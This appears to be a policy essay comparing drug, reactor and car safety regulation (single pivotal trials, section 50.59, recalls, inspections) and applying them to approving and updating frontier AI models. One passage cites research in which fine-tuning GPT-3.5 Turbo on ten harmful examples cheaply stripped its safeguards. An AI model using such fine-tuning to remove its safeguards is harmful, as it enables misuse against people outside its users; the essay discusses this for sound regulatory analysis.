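Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one well-controlled trial together with other confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who headed the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced that this would become the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they accepted the arithmetic above but argued that it matters most when companies test inert substances. Companies now know much more about how their drugs act in the body, they wrote,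 and a second trial does not fix a poor comparison group or a badly chosen measure of success. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

They are right that two bad trials can be weaker evidence than one good one, but a good trial is still more convincing when another confirms it. Their argument from biology depends on how well biology predicts success. By FDA's figures, most drugs that enter Phase 3 go no further, although all looked promising enough to get that far. Some fail for reasons other than efficacy, such as safety or money, but the figures give little reason to assume that a drug with a plausible mechanism will work.

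The FDA's new default of a single pivotal trial for most drugs may change less than the announcement implied. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drug approvals most often rested on one study. Prasad and Makary anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that defaults influence what institutions do. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

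FDA's draft guidance, issued in June, is more cautious than the article. A company with one ordinary trial generally needs strong confirmation from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without that confirmation, the single trial must be highly persuasive. It should typically measure something as important as death or irreversible harm, and its results should be consistent across different outcomes and groups of patients. Early-phase studies may then be enough to confirm it. If there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, the usual 2.5 percent significance level may be too lenient. For a deadly disease with no good treatment, FDA may accept a looser level, because rejecting a useful drug would do more harm.

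According to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, the acting commissioner said in July, after Makary's departure, that some policies Makary had announced in journal articles were not FDA policy, but did not name the one-trial article among them. So FDA still supports relying on one trial, with conditions it has set out only in draft.

### Reactors: adequate protection

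The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The NRC must have "reasonable assurance" of this, which is less than certainty. Neither phrase has an official numerical meaning. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations.

The NRC sometimes orders changes, known as backfits, to plants it has already licensed. In 1985 it adopted a rule requiring the benefits of a backfit to justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. According to *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a case summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court held that the rule improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs. In a 1989 opinion,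 *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the court described the problem more narrowly, explaining that the NRC could not let costs influence what counted as adequate protection.

The NRC could still weigh costs when it wanted more safety than that minimum. It rewrote the rule to make this distinction clear, and the court upheld the new version, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports.

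Suppose a $20 million change to a plant would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would do $10 billion of damage. Over 30 years the change would avoid about $3 million in expected damage. The NRC has little basis for ordering the change if the plant already provides adequate protection. If it doesn't, the NRC must require the change or another remedy, whatever the cost.

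The outcome can therefore depend on whether the NRC treats a hazard as a matter of adequate protection, and the court did not make the agency define that term in advance. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare equipment and plans for cooling their reactors through a long loss of power. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

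### The 1986 safety goals in numbers

The NRC came closer to a numerical answer in a 1986 policy statement, which set two objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

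The usual conversion starts from round figures for deaths in the United States.

| | Annual risk from other causes | 0.1 percent of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | About 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Death from cancer | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |

Engineers find it easier to estimate how often a reactor will fail than how many people nearby will die, so the NRC also uses targets for the plant. The usual targets are less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation and less than one large early release of radiation in 100,000 years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cited the same figures in July 2026 as limits on a plant's total risk under one of the proposed new rules.

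The core-damage target is 200 times the prompt-death goal, but it is not 200 times as lax. Most core-damage accidents would not kill a particular neighbor, and the one at Three Mile Island released little radiation. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a plant meets the prompt-death goal as long as a person nearby has no more than a 5 percent chance of dying promptly in that release:

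1/100,000 × 5/100 = 1/2,000,000.

A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the targets would average one core-damage accident per century and one large early release every 1,000 years.

The policy statement was not a regulation, so a plant does not break the law by missing the statement's goals. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to NRC (1998). The agency has mainly used them to decide which further improvements are worth pursuing. The goals count only deaths, though NRC (1998) cites Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can also be a major consequence of an accident. They also use annual averages, which can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as certain maintenance shutdowns.

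The NRC's 2026 proposal would use more numerical limits in licensing. Under its draft guidance, a company would use conservative assumptions to analyze events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. It could use realistic assumptions for events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, and could generally leave out rarer events.

The advisory committee considered this workable but suggested adding limits on the consequences of events in each category. A calculation supports the suggestion. An event that happens once in 2 million years and kills 100,000 people causes 0.05 deaths a year on average. One that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10 people causes 0.001. A cutoff based only on frequency would keep the smaller risk in the analysis and drop a risk 50 times as large.

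### Cars: what a standard may demand

Under the 1966 Safety Act, a federal standard must be practicable, objective and suited to the need for motor vehicle safety. Courts worked out much of what this means in a long dispute over airbags.

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a NHTSA rule that required cars to protect people in crashes without relying on them to buckle up. The companies argued that airbags were not ready. A federal appeals court held that a standard can be practicable even if companies must improve their technology to meet it.

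The court still sent the standard back, because NHTSA had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Two dummies could fit the description but behave differently in the same crash, so a car might pass with one and fail with the other. This ruling is why NHTSA insists on tests that give identical results under identical conditions. The ruling also required the tests to rely on instruments rather than opinions.

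In 1977 the government issued a new version of the requirement, which carmakers could meet with airbags or automatic seat belts. NHTSA estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the requirement. Carmakers planned to put easily detachable automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and NHTSA said it could no longer be confident of the benefits.

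The Supreme Court rejected that decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Five also held that NHTSA could not simply assume people would use automatic belts as little as manual ones, since an automatic belt protects people until someone detaches it, while a manual belt has to be fastened first. The Court accepted that NHTSA may weigh costs, but noted that Congress had meant safety to come first. A regulator therefore needs good reasons to remove a safety standard as well as to adopt one. Congress itself eventually required airbags in a 1991 law.

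NHTSA applies a different test to defects, and can order a recall for an "unreasonable risk" even if the car meets every standard. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that collapsed, the District of Columbia Circuit held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including ordinary abuse that the manufacturer should expect, such as overloading. This test can cover hazards that nobody foresaw, but companies are less certain about what they must do, and the evidence often comes from failures on the road.

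### What each test leaves out

| | Drugs | Cars | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal test | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh risks | Compliance with standards, and no unreasonable risk from defects | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection |
| Do the product's benefits count? | Yes, for patients | Not when a carmaker certifies a car | Not toward the minimum level of protection |
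| Does the cost of safety count? | No | Yes, when NHTSA writes a standard | Only above the minimum |
| What can the first decision miss? | Rare or slow harms | Features that no standard covers | The harm from not building the reactor |

FDA acknowledges in draft guidance that a trial large enough to prove a drug effective may be too small or too short to establish its safety. For drugs taken for years for conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidance suggests that about 1,500 people should take the drug before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 500 users. Among a million users, there could still be almost 2,000 cases.

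Car safety standards don't cover the driving itself. In 2016 NHTSA tied 94 percent of crashes to a human choice or error, so once software does the driving, the standards leave out the part of the car most likely to cause a crash.

The safety standard for reactors leaves out the risks of the alternative. If the NRC refuses a plant and a utility burns coal instead, air pollution may kill more people than the reactor would have. The 1986 policy said, in general terms, that nuclear power should be no riskier than competing ways to generate electricity, but a plant that meets this goal must still provide adequate protection.

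The NRC is now giving more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. It considered the economic and security benefits when it drafted its 2026 proposal, as a 2024 law and President Trump's executive order directed. The proposal would also allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified the risks. People living near such a site might reasonably object, since they would bear most of the risk while the benefits spread across the country.

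### What a test for an AI model would have to specify

A law could require "adequate protection" from a frontier model, but someone would still have to decide whose safety counts and against which harms. A patient who takes a drug gets its benefits along with its risks, but if someone uses a model to make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. They are more like a reactor's neighbors, which is a reason to set a minimum level of protection regardless of how much the model benefits its users.

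The law would also need a baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose a group of terrorists has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with a new model. The model adds 2 in 1,000. If a rival then releases an equally capable model, that second model adds almost nothing, although the total risk is still three times what it was before the first. A limit on added risk alone would let each company justify its model by pointing to the previous release, while a limit on total risk could block a model that added no risk.

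A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does not work, which the company must overturn. An equivalent test of a model's safety would start from the assumption that the model is dangerous. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the model and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. Among ten million such attempts, almost 10,000 could still succeed. This estimate also assumes that attackers choose their requests as the testers did, but attackers will look for requests the testers missed.

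The attempts might also fail because the test was weak. FDA faces a similar problem when a company tries to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, since similar results could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The agency therefore looks for earlier trials in which the old drug had a large and consistent effect. An AI law could likewise require that a test first detect the dangerous ability in a model known to have it.

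Finally, the law would have to specify when a model must pass the test and how to treat abilities that nobody has tested. A test required only before public release would not cover internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model. If the law allowed everything that no standard addressed, as car regulation does, a company could release a model whose most dangerous ability nobody had thought to test.

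## What happens when an approved product is changed?

An approval covers a product as it was when the regulator reviewed it, but companies keep changing their products afterward. Plant operators replace worn equipment, drug companies move production to new factories, and carmakers send software updates to cars that customers already own. Companies would put off improvements, including safer parts, if every change needed a fresh review, but if changes were never reviewed, a company could win approval for one product and sell another.

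### Reactors: section 50.59

The NRC licenses a reactor based on a set of requirements, analyses and commitments called the licensing basis. Much of this is in the final safety analysis report, which the operator must keep up to date. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license amendment for significant changes but lets the NRC define what counts as significant. The NRC does so in section 50.59 of its regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), which covers changes to the plant and its procedures, as well as experiments that the safety report does not describe.

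The operator first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the license. If it would, the operator needs a license amendment.

Next, the operator screens the change. The rule applies only if the change affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting a pump room affects none of these. The rule also excludes routine maintenance, but adopting a new fuel design does not count as maintenance, according to an NRC-published response to comments on the guidance.

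If the change affects a design function, the operator must answer eight questions in a written evaluation. If any answer is yes, the operator needs a license amendment before making the change.

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. The operator wants to replace both pumps' analog controllers with digital ones that run the same software.

| Would the change... | Answer for the new controllers |
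|---|---|
| 1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | No. The pumps start only after an accident has begun. |
| 2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | No. In tests, each new controller fails less often than the old one. |
| 3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse? | No. The pumps start as quickly and deliver as much water. |
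| 4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report more than minimally worse? | No. If one pump breaks down, the other still supplies enough water. |
| 5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover? | No. The controllers do nothing during normal operation. |
| 6. make possible an equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not cover? | Yes. A fault in the shared software could stop both pumps. |
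| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No. The temperature limit for the metal around the fuel stays the same. |
| 8. depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis? | No. The engineers use the same methods. |

The new controllers need an amendment even though each is more reliable than the one it replaces. The safety report assumed that a single fault would leave one pump working, but a fault in the new software could stop both. The operator could apply for the amendment or replace only one controller, so that a software fault would leave the other pump available. It might then be able to make that change on its own authority.

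The operator must keep its written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore learn of a change long after the operator has made it.

The NRC added the word "minimal" in 1999, when it rewrote the section. The older rule already let operators make some changes without approval (Federal Register, 1999), but according to the NRC, they applied its criteria inconsistently.

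### Risk numbers and new methods

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let operators answer the first two questions by running the plant's risk analysis with and without the change and comparing the results. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the annual frequency of core damage and less than 5 in 100 million to the annual frequency of a large early release of radiation. The plant's totals would also have to stay below the NRC's usual targets of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

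These limits would allow many small changes to add up to a large increase in risk. A plant with an estimated core-damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year could make almost 160 changes, each just under the limit, before that frequency reached 1 in 10,000. The estimated risk would then be five times as high, although no single change had counted as more than minimal.

The operator would also have to show that the plant kept its safety margins and its independent layers of protection. The advisory committee worried about this requirement because the draft guidance gives detailed numerical limits but little advice on judging margins and layers. NRC staff currently check those judgments when they review amendments. The committee advised the staff to look closely at the first "self-approvals" under the new provision and tighten the guidance if necessary.

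The numerical route would not help the operator with the two digital controllers, because they fail on the sixth question, which the proposal would not change. The proposal would make a separate change to the eighth question but leave the rest of the last six as they are.

That change concerns calculation methods. At present, an operator may alter a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another only if the NRC has approved it for that use. One comment on the guidance gave the example of moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation, which changed the results by less than 1 percent. The NRC now argues that this rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate methods, because even those may require an amendment.

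Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's program for checking its models. The program would have to test whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether its results match real data, and how uncertain those results are. The operator could then change a method without further approval if the new method passed these tests. The NRC would need to approve the program for each kind of method, because a check that suits a model of water flow may not suit a model of fuel damage.

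The NRC expects this to be particularly useful for new kinds of reactor, whose operators could improve their models as they collect data. The advisory committee was less sure, because it thought developers of advanced reactors might struggle to show that their models were credible. It expected the program to appeal to established vendors, which have decades of test results. The committee's argument is more convincing for a first reactor, but the NRC's becomes stronger after the reactor has run for a few years.

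Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists the changes to section 50.59 as one of 17 key provisions in the wider licensing package. Public comments closed on August 31. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave February 26, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule. In early December, operators still had to follow the existing section.

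On June 11, 2026, the NRC issued a separate, final guide, Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an industry method for evaluating changes at plants whose licensing basis relies heavily on risk analysis. According to the agency's Federal Register notice (2026), the eight criteria "may not readily apply" to such plants because the NRC wrote them for reactors licensed in the older way. Use of the guide is voluntary, but an operator that chooses to follow it must request an exemption from section 50.59 and propose matching license conditions.

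### Drugs: four tiers

The FDA sorts manufacturing changes by how likely they are to harm a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The more likely the harm, the longer the company must wait before distributing the changed drug.

| Tier | When the company may ship the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-approval supplement | After FDA approves the change | Adding a new inactive ingredient to a tablet |
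| Change effective in 30 days | 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects | Replacing a mixing machine with one of a different design that runs the same process |
| Change effective at once | As soon as FDA receives the supplement | Adding a test that gives more assurance of the drug's purity |
| Annual report | At once, with a description in the next yearly report | Removing a dye that only colors the tablet |

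FDA can still reject a change in either of the two middle tiers. During the 30 days, it can tell the company that the change needs prior approval. If it rejects a change that has already taken effect, it can order the company to stop shipping the altered product.

A new use for an approved drug needs more evidence, even if the tablet stays the same. If Vertex wanted to sell suzetrigine for long-term nerve pain, it would have to file a supplement with clinical evidence that the drug worked for that condition.

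Most label changes need prior approval too, but a company may add or strengthen a warning at once when new information justifies it. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a patient who lost part of an arm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that it could not have given a stronger warning without FDA's permission. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that the company was responsible for its label at all times and could be liable for failing to strengthen the warning.

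Drug companies can also seek approval for a change before they are ready to make it. In a comparability protocol, a company describes the planned change, the tests it will run and the results it must get. If FDA approves the protocol, it may let the company use a faster tier for the change. A company that expects to add several factories could agree on the tests with FDA once, rather than separately for each factory.

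### AI medical devices: approving future changes

Software changes more often than factories do. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrained its software every few months might have to return to the FDA each time.

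In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA approve a change-control plan together with the device. The company may then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The section covers both cleared devices and higher-risk ones that need premarket approval.

FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance asks for three things:

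- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for FDA to review each one
- a protocol that explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Suppose a program finds 90 percent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the company wants to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The company's plan for the change could require a test on images not used in training, and allow a release only if the program still found at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs without raising more false alarms. A version that found 88 percent would fail, even if it raised half as many false alarms. Teaching the program to detect pneumonia as well would fall outside the plan, since doctors would be using it for a different purpose.

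In February 2020, before the 2022 law, FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. Such plans are still unusual. FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, and only a small minority had one, though many of the devices predate the law.

A plan works best when the company can predict what it will change and measure the result. If it discovers a new technique a year later, it will probably have to go back to the FDA.

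### Cars: no review, before or after

A carmaker may change a model during production, or send new software to cars already sold, without NHTSA's approval. In 2018, Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Within days, Tesla sent out a software update that no regulator had reviewed, and the magazine then measured 133 feet.

When a carmaker changes a model, its new cars must still meet the safety standards when it delivers them. It also may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires in a car it has already sold. If a software update makes cars violate a standard or creates a safety defect, the carmaker has to recall them, often by sending another update.

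Electric cars must make a sound at low speed so that pedestrians can hear them. In December 2020 Tesla added a feature called Boombox, which let drivers play music and other sounds through an outside speaker. NHTSA was concerned that this could drown out the required sound, and in February 2022 Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars to limit the feature. Tesla could release Boombox immediately, but the recall came more than a year later.

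NHTSA could compare Boombox with a written standard. That month Tesla also recalled about 54,000 cars because its driving software let them roll slowly through stop signs. No federal standard covered that behavior, so the recall relied on the broader test of an unreasonable safety risk.

European authorities review more of this in advance. A carmaker there must have an approved system for managing software updates and must go back to the approval authority if an update affects features that the type approval covers.

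### Four changes to an AI model

Suppose a regulator has approved a frontier model after testing it with certain safeguards, tools and settings. The developer then wants to make four changes. The first is a security patch that fixes a vulnerability in the system around the model. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected data and so alters its weights, the numbers inside the model. The third adds tools that let the model browse the web and run programs. The fourth is a larger reasoning budget, which lets the model do more computation before it answers.

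| Change | Reactor rule | Drug tiers | Change-control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No approval if a written evaluation finds that it creates no new kind of failure | Effective at once if it only adds protection | No new review if it does nothing else |
| Fine-tuning | Approval if it could cause failures that the first analysis did not cover | Prior approval, like a new formula | Allowed if the plan specified the data, tests and passing scores |
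| New tools | Approval, because they make new kinds of accident possible | Prior approval, like a new use | New review, unless the plan named and tested those tools |
| Larger reasoning budget | Unclear unless the first analysis stated a budget | Prior approval, like a higher dose | Allowed up to a maximum set in the plan |

Under the car rule, the developer could release all four changes immediately and would answer for any harm or breach of standards that followed. Without a standard for how models must behave, though, a regulator could not allege a breach and would have to argue that the updated model posed an unreasonable risk, much as NHTSA did with the stop signs.

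Security patches are the easiest changes to classify. The FDA lets companies strengthen the security of a cleared device without a new clearance if the change has no other effect. Making developers wait for approval would help attackers by delaying fixes, and could do more harm than an occasional bad patch.

The drug tiers are hard to apply to fine-tuning because developers lack a useful baseline for judging a change. A chemist can compare a tablet with its specification and measure the impurities. A developer can easily tell that a model's weights have changed, but the size of that change is a poor guide to how differently the model will behave. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and largely defeated its safeguards. They also found that harmless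 training data could weaken safeguards, though less severely. A rule that treated small training runs as minor changes would have misclassified both cases.

The reactor rule would be hard to apply to new tools for AI models. Its fifth question is whether a change could cause a different type of accident from those in the safety report, so the answer depends on how the report classifies accidents. If a developer's report listed "misuse" as a single type, a tool that let a model break into computers by itself would not add a new one. If the report listed every method of attack separately, almost any new tool would need approval. Reactor engineers have had decades to agree on a list of accidents, and AI developers have no comparable list.

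Changing the reasoning budget can change what a model does without changing its weights. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts at the budget the regulator tested, and in 10 percent at a budget ten times as large. The increase is more than minimal, but a regulator can detect it only if the approval recorded both the 2 percent rate and the budget used in the test. An approval that identified the model only by its weights would treat the two settings as the same product. If customers can choose the budget, the regulator would need to test the highest setting they can select.

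Even with a good baseline, frequent updates could add up. If a developer updated a model every two weeks and each update raised its success rate on dangerous tasks by 5 percent of the previous rate, the rate after 26 updates would be

1.05²⁶ ≈ 3.6

times the original. Each version would look almost as safe as the one before. The NRC's proposed ceiling on a plant's total risk addresses this problem, and Congress addressed a similar one in the law on change-control plans. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an older one must use the version that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

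An AI rule could likewise compare each update with the version that the regulator tested, but it would have to use the same tests on both. In 1997, NRC staff advised that a reactor operator could not judge a change by comparing an old result from one method with a new result from another. Similarly, a developer that replaced both its model and its safety tests would need to run the new tests on the old model too.

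## What catches the hazards that the first check misses?

A product that hasn't changed since it was first sold can still turn out to be dangerous, because some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in the first tests. NHTSA depends most on finding these harms later, since it doesn't approve cars before they are sold. FDA and the NRC also need ways to correct approvals that rested on incomplete evidence.

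### Drug harms that trials are too small to show

Suppose a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it. The chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If no patient suffers the harm, researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 3 in *n* users. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 patients without a case, the upper limit is

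3/3,000 = 1/1,000.

The rule assumes that someone would recognize a case. A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy young patient may well suspect a new medicine, but may not suspect one when an older patient has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common in older people anyway.

FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, later ran a three-year trial to see whether the drug also prevented growths in the colon. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients like these would expect one case in three years without the drug and about two with it, and would have no reason to blame the drug for the extra one. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at FDA, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused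 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

An earlier trial, which Merck reported in 2000, found several times as many heart attacks in patients on Vioxx as in patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The company argued that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that explained the difference. FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002, but Vioxx stayed on sale for another two and a half years.

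### Reports, records and required studies

A drug company must tell FDA within 15 days when it learns of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Doctors and patients can choose to report reactions too, but most cases probably go unreported. These reports work best for unusual illnesses. They are much weaker for common ones such as heart attacks, because FDA cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many people took the drug and how many cases went unreported.

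In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told FDA to build a system that could calculate such rates. That system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and medical records. The insurers and health systems keep their own data, run a program that FDA sends them and return the totals. FDA can then compare how often people have heart attacks on a new painkiller and on an old one. The comparison can still mislead if doctors give the new drug to sicker patients, or if the records leave out things like smoking.

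FDA can also make a company keep studying its drug after approval. About 90 percent of the follow-up studies between 1990 and 2004 were ones that companies had agreed to do but were not required to do, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. A law that took effect in March 2008 gave FDA more power to require them.

Moore and Furberg (2014) found in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up study commitments attached to the 20 new drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Eight of these drugs had received an expedited review. FDA had approved them sooner, on evidence from fewer patients, and they still had unanswered safety questions (Healio, *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study*, 2013), so they were the drugs that most needed follow-up studies.

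More recent figures look better. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with such obligations (reported in Al-Faruque 2026, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*). They counted drugs, whereas the earlier figure was for individual studies after about five years, so comparing the two figures does not show how much companies have improved.

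### Restricting a drug or removing it

When a drug is dangerous but useful, the FDA can limit how people get it. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register before they could prescribe or dispense it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

If restrictions are not enough, FDA can withdraw its approval, but the company can demand a hearing first. Most companies, like Merck, take a dangerous drug off the market voluntarily, but a company that resists can delay withdrawal for years. In 2011 FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a follow-up trial found no benefit. FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but it did not end until April 2023.

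Delay at FDA protects patients from a hazardous drug before approval but exposes them to it afterward, because people keep taking the drug while the agency decides whether to withdraw it. Congress simplified the withdrawal of accelerated approvals in December 2022. The health secretary can also suspend any approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard, though secretaries have hardly ever used that power.

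### How NHTSA finds defects

A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then recall the cars. Most recalls start this way. For the rest, the agency has to notice a pattern in owners' complaints and in manufacturers' quarterly early-warning reports, which cover deaths, injuries, warranty claims and similar data. Congress required these reports in 2000, after Firestone tires on Ford Explorers came apart and caused rollovers. If NHTSA sees a possible defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and can follow it with a longer engineering analysis.

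General Motors' ignition switch shows how a defect can escape notice despite all this information. In 2002 a GM engineer approved a switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, a bump or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the running position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Ordinary crash tests could not reveal the fault because testers leave the ignition on.

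Owners soon complained of stalling, but GM treated the problem as an inconvenience. In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made it harder to see why newer cars behaved differently. In 2007 an official in NHTSA's defects office proposed investigating why airbags in these cars had failed to inflate, but an agency panel decided that the data did not justify an investigation.

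GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had the power to act all along, but neither the company nor the agency connected the stalling to the airbags in time.

A recall also depends on owners bringing in their cars. According to NHTSA's figures, between two-thirds and three-quarters of recalled vehicles typically get repaired. If 70 percent of 2.6 million recalled cars were repaired, 780,000 would still have the defect. Carmakers can repair a much larger share when the fault is in software, since they can send the fix to every connected car.

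### Crash reports for automated cars

Since June 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, criticizes the agency for doing little with this information. The cars record millions of data points a second, but NHTSA asked for a PDF form with a written description and used the reports mainly to publish general statistics.

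Fodouop wants NHTSA to reconstruct each crash in a simulator and use what it learns to revise its standards. This could have helped with a fault like GM's, where the evidence was scattered among hundreds of ordinary accidents. But NHTSA would need new expertise, and it cannot go through a full rulemaking after every crash. Simulations would probably help it decide which cars to recall sooner than they would help it revise standards.

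### Inspectors at the reactor

Power reactors are few enough and dangerous enough that the NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. They can walk into the control room and watch the operators work, while specialists visit from regional offices. The company running the plant must also report certain events to the NRC, some within an hour.

The NRC combines this information in its Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000. The process covers seven areas of reactor safety, radiation safety and security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Inspectors rate each significant problem green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious. Plants with worse results get more inspections.

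Most findings are minor. Three radiation specialists inspected the Palisades plant in Michigan in February and March 2026 and found two violations, both rated green, meaning very low safety significance. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the inspection report, gave the company 30 days to contest them. The NRC issued the report on August 31, more than five months after the inspection ended.

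Inspectors can still miss a serious problem for years. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The NRC had suspected cracks there the previous autumn and drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31, but then agreed to let the company run the reactor until mid-February.

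The NRC has acted faster on other occasions. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The plant did not restart until 1989.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved a cut in routine inspections. Together with changes from the year before, it reduces inspection at a typical reactor by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

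The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours but find very little. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, resident inspectors will take on some of the regional teams' work, and inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. Inspectors will also write up fewer findings of very low significance, although operators must still correct every violation.

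NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo recording the decision, schedules a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years rather than every year. The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will also come every three years, with two fewer members and a narrower task. The commissioners separately decided that the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

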